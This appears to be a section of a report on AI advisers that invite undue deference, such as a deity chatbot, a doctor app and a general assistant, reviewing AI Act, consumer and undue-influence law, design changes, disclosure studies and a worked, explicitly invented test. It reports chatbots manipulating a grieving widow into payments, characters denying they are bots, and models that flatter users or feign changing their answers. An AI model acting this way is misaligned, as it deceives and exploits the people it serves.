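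Requiring both a serious decision and a claim to authority would keep doctrine outside the high-risk category. The deity chatbot could quote scripture and console the widow without any high-risk duties. Before it advised her to sell the house, its maker would have to test how often such advice harmed users, document the results, arrange for a person to review warning signs and tell users about that review. The doctor app's maker would still have these duties if it relabelled the app a wellbeing product but kept the title and the medical advice. Makers could avoid the duties by giving up the persona, but that would remove the feature lawmakers wanted to discourage.

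The narrowest of the three versions is therefore the most defensible, but it depends on the assumption that a claim to authority increases undue deference. The evidence for this is still weak, and if the persona makes little difference, the category would burden religious apps without protecting their users. The Commission doesn't have to report on new areas until August 2028, which leaves enough time to test first whether a god's name and voice increase undue deference.

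## Checking consumer, professional and undue-influence law

Most AI advisers fall outside the strictest parts of the AI Act, but older laws may apply to them. Legislatures and courts have long regulated who may use a professional title, what a seller may promise and when a spiritual adviser may keep a follower's money. These rules vary by jurisdiction, so an assessor needs to check them wherever the system has users.

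### Professional titles in California, Illinois and Nevada

California has long made it a crime to falsely imply that you hold a medical licence. According to *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier laws explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that posed as medical providers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, extends them to AI. Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system now breaks the law if the system's advertising or functions use a title that falsely implies a health licence. They also break it if they imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the board that licenses the profession can seek an injunction.

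In California, the doctor app would probably break this law even if it told every user that it was software. Nobody would have to prove that the title changed a patient's decision. But the law refers to a "term, letter, or phrase", so it might not cover a photograph of a white coat, and it does not restrict confident wording. It covers only licensed health professions, so it would not have stopped Catholic Answers from calling its character Father Justin.

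Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy itself as well as the use of professional titles. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2025, and the law firm Orrick's tracker still listed it in August 2026. It bans AI specifically programmed to do the work of a mental health professional. Providers also may not state or imply that a system is a therapist, counsellor or doctor, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described a similar Pennsylvania bill, which was still a proposal in January 2026.

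The Illinois act exempts religious counselling, but only if clergy or other religious leaders provide it as part of their religious duties and don't present it as therapy. A start-up's deity chatbot doesn't fit that description. A church could argue that its clergy counsel people through a chatbot such as Apostle Stephen, but the argument is hard to accept if the clergy never see the conversations.

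Without the exemption, the deity chatbot is illegal only if it also offers therapy. Illinois defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. Read literally, "improve" might cover any app that comforts a widow, though lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that. The maker could also rely on an exception for self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The maker would face much greater legal risk if it advertised the chatbot as a cure for depression. Nevada's act has no religious exemption, but it defines care more narrowly, in terms of mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders.

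In Nevada, the maker of even a general assistant could be liable if a user asks the assistant to act as a trained psychologist and it replies that it is one. The maker is liable only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed the claim, so a maker that had read hundreds of such replies and changed nothing would have a weaker defence than one that had never seen any.

Federal law could still override these state laws. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration was pressing Congress to do this, but that Congress had already refused twice.

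### The "robot lawyer" that nobody had tested

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving customers. The company had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal work.

In January 2025, FTC commissioners voted 5–0 to approve a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. According to the FTC's summary of the proposed settlement, the restriction also covers claims that DoNotPay can replace any professional service.

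The FTC accused DoNotPay of lacking evidence for its claims, so it did not have to show that the chatbot had lost anyone a lawsuit. The same approach would work against a doctor app whose maker said it was as good as a physician but had never compared the two. It would also work against a deity chatbot whose maker advertised that every answer came from scripture. Because DoNotPay settled, no court ruled on the accusations, and the order binds only that company.

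### Utah's permission to prescribe

Utah has allowed an AI system to do part of a doctor's job. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

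| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two of them approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions are sensible, but small samples limit what meeting them can prove. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 89%. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be about 1 in 170. The physicians also review a prescription that the AI has already written, so they may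 defer to it. It would be a better test if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that such agreements adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, which is 12 months for Nolla. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that it is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla to imply otherwise in its advertising, but factual statements don't count as implying endorsement. Nolla can therefore advertise that Utah authorised the pilot, and some patients will probably take that as a recommendation.

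Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, so patients know who is responsible for a bad prescription. A company that merely gives its app a doctor's title has not committed to accepting that responsibility.

Many doctors are uneasy about the approach. In January 2026 Utah had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania called this "giving something that is not human a medical license". In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).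 ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three more such pilots in the autumn, covering acne, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

### False claims and vulnerable consumers in the EU

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading consumers or putting unfair pressure on them. It applies to a paid chatbot whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Authorities can demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as false if the trader has none.

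The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator needn't prove that they influenced anyone. These include falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness or that a public or private body has approved the product. The ban on false claims of approval would cover a deity chatbot that invented an endorsement from a temple.

Bereaved people get more protection under the directive than under the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups. The directive protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. As under the AI Act, authorities then consider the effect on an average member of that group. In deciding whether a trader used undue pressure, they must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's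 judgement, and a husband's death is a clear example.

"Credulity" is an awkward word to apply to believers, because a regulator that called all worshippers credulous would insult them and judge their religion. It would do better to rely on the bereavement, which it can establish without taking a view about the god.

The directive covers only commercial decisions, such as whether to subscribe or pay for a ritual. A widower's decision to stop taking his heart medicine is probably outside it, however dangerous. A church's free chatbot may also fall outside it, unless the church is acting as a trader. Where the directive applies, member states must give consumers access to remedies such as compensation or cancelling the contract.

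### Gifts to spiritual advisers in England

English courts can undo a gift to a spiritual adviser even if the adviser did not lie. The leading case is *Allcard v Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. Mary Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given about £7,000 to its superior, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The judges found that Skinner had not been dishonest, but held that the law presumes undue influence in such a relationship. Lord Justice Lindley called religious influence "the most dangerous and the most powerful" kind. Allcard still lost, because she had left the sisterhood in 1879 and did not sue until 1885.

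The House of Lords restated the rule on presumed undue influence in 2001, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*. The presumption arises when someone has placed trust and confidence in another person and then enters into a transaction that calls for an explanation. In some relationships, including those with a spiritual or medical adviser, the law assumes the influence without proof. Once the presumption arises, the recipient must show that the giver acted freely, for example after taking independent advice.

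Suppose an English widow pays the deity chatbot's maker £6,000 for rituals. The maker would argue that she trusted the god, not the company, and that software can't be anyone's spiritual adviser. She would reply that the company chose the persona, supplied all the advice and kept the money. Her reply seems stronger, since the rule is meant to stop people from keeping what they gain through such influence. But a court might hesitate to add a software company to a list of relationships developed for people. She could avoid that difficulty by using her chat logs to prove that she did in fact rely on the company's product for guidance.

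The amount matters too. A £10 subscription needs no special explanation, but a £6,000 payment from a woman with modest savings does. The maker could strengthen its position by imposing a waiting period before any large payment and urging her to talk to someone independent first. A chatbot that told her to keep the ritual secret from her children would weaken that position.

The doctrine of undue influence would not help her if she sold her house to a stranger on the god's advice. The company would have received nothing to return, and an innocent buyer who paid a fair price would normally keep the house. No English court appears to have applied the presumption of undue influence to an AI system.

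### Abuse of weakness in France

France treats some of the same conduct as a crime. Since 2001, its penal code has punished people who fraudulently abuse someone's weakness and lead that person to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The weakness may come from causes such as age, illness or a psychological condition, and it must be obvious or known to the offender.

The 2001 offence also covered people in a state of psychological subjection. A law of 10 May 2024 made creating or maintaining that state a separate offence when done through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques likely to impair judgement. The subjection must seriously damage the victim's health or lead to a seriously harmful act or omission. The basic maximum for either offence is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. A company can be fined up to five times as much.

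The steering version of the deity chatbot fits much of this description. It repeatedly tells a widow that her husband is suffering, and she pays €6,000 she can't afford. If she was ill with grief and the maker knew it, a prosecutor could consider a charge of abuse of weakness. If months of messages had left her unable to refuse anything the chatbot asked, psychological subjection would fit better.

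The hardest part would be proving intent. A company commits a crime in France only through its governing bodies or representatives, so a prosecutor would need to connect the offence to people who ran the business. A conviction is unlikely if the model learned to demand money and nobody noticed, but the case becomes much stronger if a director saw the messages, noticed that they raised revenue and let them continue. The European Commission's reading of the AI Act is stricter because it doesn't require any human to have intended the manipulation.

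### Preaching by AI in China

China regulates who may preach online, which most democracies avoid doing. National measures in force since March 2022 forbid organisations and individuals to preach online without permission. Registered religious bodies can get a licence to have their own clergy and teachers preach on their own platforms. In September 2025 the religious affairs authority added a code of conduct for clergy online. It bars them from preaching through livestreams, short videos and chat groups outside licensed platforms.

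The 2025 code governs the conduct of clergy, so it doesn't directly apply to software companies. The 2022 measures are a greater obstacle to deity chatbots. A start-up is not a registered religious body, and its chatbot is neither a member of the clergy nor a teacher at a religious school, so a chatbot that preached to the Chinese public as a deity would very probably be illegal. A licensed temple might have more room to use AI to answer questions about its own texts, but a sermon that no registered person delivers is hard to reconcile with the rules.

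China's internet regulator also published draft measures in December 2025 on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would prohibit content that carries on illegal religious activities, as well as "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also forbid services from imitating an elderly user's relatives, so the deity chatbot could not speak to an elderly widow as her husband. The final rules may differ from the draft, so an assessor should check the current text before relying on these provisions.

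The Chinese rules would prevent some of the harms that the deity chatbot could cause, but partly by letting the state choose who may speak about religion. They would also block the version of the app that comforts users along with the version that steers them.

### What courts will not decide

Courts in many countries avoid ruling on whether a religious belief is true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), leaders of the "I AM" movement faced fraud charges after raising money with claims that they could heal the sick. The US Supreme Court held that a jury could not judge whether the leaders' religious claims were true, though the trial court had let the jury consider whether the leaders sincerely believed them. In 2014, a London magistrates' court dismissed a former Mormon's attempt to prosecute the head of the Mormon church for fraud over its teachings.

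The sincerity test would be harder to use against some makers of religious chatbots than others. Vikas Sahu, who founded GitaGPT, may well believe that Krishna's word guides its advice, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he doesn't. But if the founder of another app knows that it never consults scripture, he can't sincerely advertise that it does. Courts can also decide cases about money and property without deciding theological questions. The judges in *Allcard* examined the rules about obedience and outside advice, and did not have to decide whether God wanted the gift.

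Freedom of speech sets a further limit in the United States. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from using talk therapy to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (31 March 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counsellor who challenged the ban. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* explains that the majority saw the ban as viewpoint discrimination, because counsellors could support a transition but not discourage one. Labelling speech as therapy does not remove its protection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026), the ruling is likely to make it harder for states to defend laws regulating medical practice against free-speech challenges.

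The Illinois and Nevada restrictions on AI therapy may be easier to defend, since they don't favour one view over another. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law on the content of therapy would have raised a closer question. Bans on false titles are even easier to defend, because the Constitution does not protect fraud. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

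### What these laws cover that the AI Act does not

The older laws fill several of the gaps left by the AI Act's bans, but each depends on where the user lives.

| Situation | AI Act's bans | Older law that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| The deity chatbot falsely advertises a temple's endorsement and a user loses €20 | Unlikely, because the harm is small | EU consumer law |
| A widow makes a large gift after months of devotion, without any deception | Unlikely, without a prohibited technique | English undue influence |
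| The doctor app uses its title, but nobody is harmed | Unlikely | California's title law |
| The general assistant gives poor moral advice for free | Unlikely | None obvious |
| A widow sells her house to a stranger on the god's advice | Only if a prohibited technique led her to sell | Possibly the French offences, if somebody at the company knew |

These laws can also get a user her money back. A fine under the AI Act punishes the company but doesn't compensate the widow. She could seek compensation under EU consumer law or recover a gift under English law.

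None of these laws prohibits deference itself. They depend on something an outsider can identify, such as a title, a false claim, a payment or an abuse of weakness. If users merely accept the general assistant's moral advice, its maker has probably broken no law, and reducing their deference will depend on how the maker designs the product.

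## Changing the system and checking that deference falls

A maker can try to reduce undue deference by changing how a system presents itself, how it answers or what it tells users about its limits. Researchers have tested few of these changes on people who then had to make a decision, so a maker should measure the effect of each change it makes.

### Dropping the title and the first-person voice

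If users defer because a god or a doctor seems to be speaking, the obvious change is to remove that impression. The deity chatbot could write "this scripture teaches" instead of "I ask you", and the doctor app could call itself a symptom guide.

The evidence that changing the system reduces deference is indirect. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites a study by Janson in which a name, a face and a sociable style increased users' trust in a chatbot. Research reviewed in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) found that human-like features made people more likely to comply with a chatbot's requests. Those chatbots had ordinary human traits, so the findings don't show how much speaking as a god would add to trust or compliance.

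The main drawback of dropping the persona is that it may be what comforts the widow, and it is certainly what the maker sells. As a compromise, the maker could keep the god's voice for reading scripture and drop it whenever she asks about money, medicine or the house.

If an AI system keeps its persona, it should at least disclose that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that systems do this whenever a user directly asks, so role play can continue undisturbed until then. It also provides a test that asks text and voice systems whether they are artificial during ordinary conversation, during role play and after prompts designed to make them deny it. The test would catch characters like those in Text With Jesus that reportedly deny being bots, but disclosure on request won't help users who never think to ask.

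### Linking sources and stating uncertainty

Quotations and links, such as Magisterium AI's citations, let users check an answer. But a link that nobody opens may only make the answer look more authoritative. An assessor could test whether links help by giving users some wrong answers with links to passages that contradict those answers, then counting how many users open the links and change their minds.

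Having the app state its uncertainty makes its wording less confident, but this helps only if it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the app gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If those 20 include eight of the mistakes, a marked answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one has a 2.5% chance, so users can tell when to see a doctor. If the app marks 20 answers at random, both kinds are wrong about 10% of the time, so the marks are useless and may even do harm by making users reject good advice.

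Sometimes a system should decline to answer. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this on questions of Islamic law, where the right ruling can depend on the school of law. Every model performed worse in Arabic than in English. A maker who has checked how an app expresses doubt in English should therefore check again in every other language it supports.

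### Giving several views or asking questions first

A system that asks questions before giving a verdict has less chance to flatter users or make their decisions for them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, suggest using this interview style and including several perspectives in each answer, but they did not test either idea.

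When the user asks about the colleague's false expenses, the general assistant could first ask how much money is involved and whether the user has spoken to him. It could then set out the arguments for and against reporting him.

This takes time, which is dangerous when the user has chest pain. Users may also dislike it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people preferred sycophantic AI to systems that pushed back. The questions can also steer the user's decision. If the assistant asks only about the colleague's children, it more or less tells the user to keep quiet. An assessor could test for this by having one group answer questions about the colleague's family first and another answer questions about the employer's losses first, then checking whether the two groups reach very different decisions.

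### Replying when the user disagrees

A user who objects to an answer is using her own judgement, and the reply can encourage or discourage that. Alnasser and colleagues scripted six kinds of objection, in which a simulated user said that a fact was wrong, that the answer lacked evidence, that the model was incompetent, that the answer contradicted established knowledge, that the model had no right to advise, or that the advice could cause harm. Each objection had mild, medium and strong versions. Fourteen models produced 32,340 replies, and another model labelled each reply in four ways.

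| What the label recorded | Results |
|---|---|
| What happened to the original claim | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Who had authority on the question | The model itself 75.0%; an outside expert or source, or the user, 25.0% |
| How the model treated the user | Validated her 85.1%, neutral 12.6%, pushed back 2.3% |
| What supported the reply | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0%, a general appeal to authority or nothing 32.1% |

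Models therefore often sounded as if they had changed their answers when they had not. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may read an apology as a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered. One simple remedy would be for the model to state plainly whether its answer has changed, and why.

The kind of objection mattered too. When models gave advice, a demand for evidence made them 9.4 points more likely than usual to keep their recommendation, while telling them they had no right to advise made them 6.7 points less likely. Both objections gave the models no new information about the user's situation.

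The study doesn't show how often models should have changed their answers. About 96% of their first answers to factual questions were correct, so dropping one was usually a mistake, but the study had no such check for advice. The four categories for the original claim are also rough, because two people labelling the same replies agreed on the category only 69% of the time.

### Referring users to people

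Referral addresses the lack of a human adviser and gives users a second opinion. After objections, the models often pointed users who wanted health or legal advice to a professional or another outside source. They did so in 32.7% of replies about financial advice, but in only 14.6% of those about religious advice. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that religion has no single recognised expert to refer people to.

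*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in answers to everyday questions. In informal experiments, models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach, but rarely to a pastor, priest or imam. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, also named therapists among the people models suggest.

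In May 2026 they ran a broader, formal test. They asked models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, and checked whether each answer mentioned religion at all, even by naming a faith, suggesting prayer or referring to clergy. Axios reports that models mentioned religion in 16% of answers about grief and loss, while Americans thought it belonged in 59%. For family, parenting and forgiveness the figures were 10% and 55%, and for personal ethics 5% and 45%. Since referrals to clergy counted as mentions, models made them in at most 16% of their answers about grief. The gap between models and the public is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the 150 with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343.

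More referrals to clergy could feel like proselytising to users who aren't religious, and the model might favour some faiths. Another study from the same group of universities found that every model tested steered people who asked about conversion, typically towards Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism and away from Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. A safer approach is to ask whose judgement the user trusts, and to mention religious leaders as one possibility.

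### What people wanted from AI in prayer

Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, asked Korean Christians what they would want from an AI prayer aid. Eight people kept diaries of their prayers for two weeks. The researchers identified four values in the diaries: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then designed four imaginary AI prayer aids and showed storyboards of them to 21 people.

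Participants cared most about authenticity, by which they meant a genuine connection to God. Many felt that the mere presence of AI weakened it, especially when the AI guided the prayer too much. They disagreed about details such as typing prayers into a system, which one participant found helpful for reflection and another found tedious.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should leave users room to find their own meaning, and should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate choice. The deity chatbot, for example, could offer the widow a verse and let her write the prayer. The study was small and nobody used a working product, so people who already pay for a prayer app may want something different. Still, the study suggests that religious users can receive less guidance without losing something they value.

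### Reminding users that they are talking to a machine

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is the easiest change to make, and the AI Act already requires disclosure. Reminders should reduce deference if users have forgotten that no person or god is there, but some researchers think they could increase trust instead.

Krook bases this claim on *Towards Informed AI Interactions* (2023), by Norberto Nuno de Andrade and colleagues. The study was part of Open Loop, a programme in which more than 50 European AI companies tried out requirements of the proposed AI Act, according to *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023). According to Krook, users trusted an application more when they knew it was AI. He also notes that these users had expected to deal with an AI, so their expectations may explain part of the result. Meta, which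 has an interest in how strict labelling rules are, funded the study. The finding is also about trust, which doesn't reliably predict whether people follow advice.

By contrast, *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which disclosing AI involvement usually lowered trust, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann. But those experiments measured trust in people and organisations that admitted using AI, rather than trust in a chatbot that admitted being one.

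Two newer experiments measured influence directly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The study could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it, so they hadn't missed it. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade did reduce persuasion. A deity chatbot that asks for donations should therefore disclose that purpose as well as the fact that it is AI.

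Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner identified the chatbot as AI and had no detectable effect. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust, but did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

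The title may overstate the contrast between perceptions and influence. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and the true reduction could be as large as 0.2, about the same size as the effect on trust. The experiment does rule out a large benefit.

Reminders might also hurt some users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. For example, a widow who opens the app at night because she is lonely may not be helped by a message that nobody is there. The paper does not test this claim, and MSUToday (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how best to word reminders and how reminders affect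 emotional dependence.

On this evidence, a plain AI label should have little effect on deference. It is still worth having, because people are entitled to know what they are talking to, but a maker shouldn't count it as a safeguard against bad advice.

### What developers ask of their models

A maker who builds on another company's model also inherits that company's rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduced a new version of the company's public description of how models should behave. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

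*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that show how a model should help users without deciding for them. If a user wants to send an angry email that she may regret, the model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. According to the passages, a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

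The general assistant could follow this rule by telling the user that an innocent colleague might get the blame for the missing money, then leaving the choice to her. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, already included the aim that models "empower users to make their own best decisions". OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

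Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. An assessor can turn a rule into a test case fairly easily, but has to look for a character trait across many different conversations. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the constitution or in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

Parts of OpenAI's new guidance on agency are defaults, and developers can direct their own applications within the boundaries the guidance sets. The deity chatbot's maker might therefore write a prompt that weakens those defaults. An assessor should test the finished app and not rely on the rules for the underlying model.

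### Why training on approval works against these aims

Developers often train models on people's preferences between replies. Alnasser and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy partly to biases in this data. Claude's users also approved of potentially harmful conversations at a higher rate than conversations overall.

A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose people choose between two replies to a moral question. Reply A is an instant verdict, and reply B is a question about what matters to the user. If people prefer A 60% of the time, a standard reward model, which is trained to predict such choices, would score A higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

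The developer next trains the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. The weight of this penalty is usually called β. If the chatbot used to give both replies equally often, β is 0.1 and training reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of A become:

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

The chatbot now gives the instant verdict about 98% of the time, although 40% of people wanted the question.

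The Model Spec warns against optimising for immediate approval. A developer could instead ask users to rate advice a month later, when they know more about how it turned out. That would reveal some regrets but not false beliefs that users still hold. For the doctor app, a panel of doctors can score the replies, so its maker has little reason to rely on users' approval.

### Testing new versions of the doctor app

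Suppose the doctor app's maker is considering two replacements for the current version. The targeted version asks about missing symptoms and expresses doubt only in the kinds of cases where the app is often wrong. The blanket version adds the same warning to every answer: "This may be wrong. Consult a doctor."

The assessor randomly assigns 1,800 volunteers to the three versions, 600 to each. Everyone reads ten descriptions of symptoms and, for each one, gets the app's advice and chooses whether to see a doctor today or wait. The advice is right in eight cases. In the other two, the app advises waiting even though a panel of doctors has agreed that the patient should go. All the results are invented.

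| | Current version | Targeted version | Blanket version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 4,800) | 4,320 (90%) | 4,272 (89%) | 3,360 (70%) |
| Wrong advice followed (of 1,200) | 840 (70%) | 540 (45%) | 600 (50%) |
| Right decisions (of 6,000) | 4,680 (78%) | 4,932 (82%) | 3,960 (66%) |

The targeted version is a good change because people followed much less of the wrong advice and almost as much of the right advice as before. The blanket version is a bad change. It cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 70% to 50%, but it also cut the share of right advice they followed by 20 points. Users became more suspicious of all the advice and no better at telling good advice from bad. An assessor who looked only at over-reliance would still approve the blanket version, because people followed less of the wrong advice.

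Before the test, the assessor should decide how much correct advice she is willing to let people reject. The targeted version lost one point in this sample, but the true loss could be nearly three points if each person's decisions are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.2). If she will accept a loss of at most two points, she needs more volunteers.

She also has to adjust for how often the real app is wrong, because the test deliberately included extra mistakes. If the app is wrong in 5% of real cases, the targeted version raises the share of right decisions only from 87.0% to 87.3%. If it is wrong in fewer than about 3.8%, the one-point drop in following good advice outweighs the 25-point drop in following bad advice, and the share falls slightly. The change may still be worth making if the mistakes it prevents are the most dangerous. To judge that, the panel would need to rate how serious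 each wrong decision is.

Volunteers who see a warning for the first time may also pay more attention to it than regular users do. The assessor should repeat the test with people who have used the new version for a month, and again whenever the maker replaces the underlying model.
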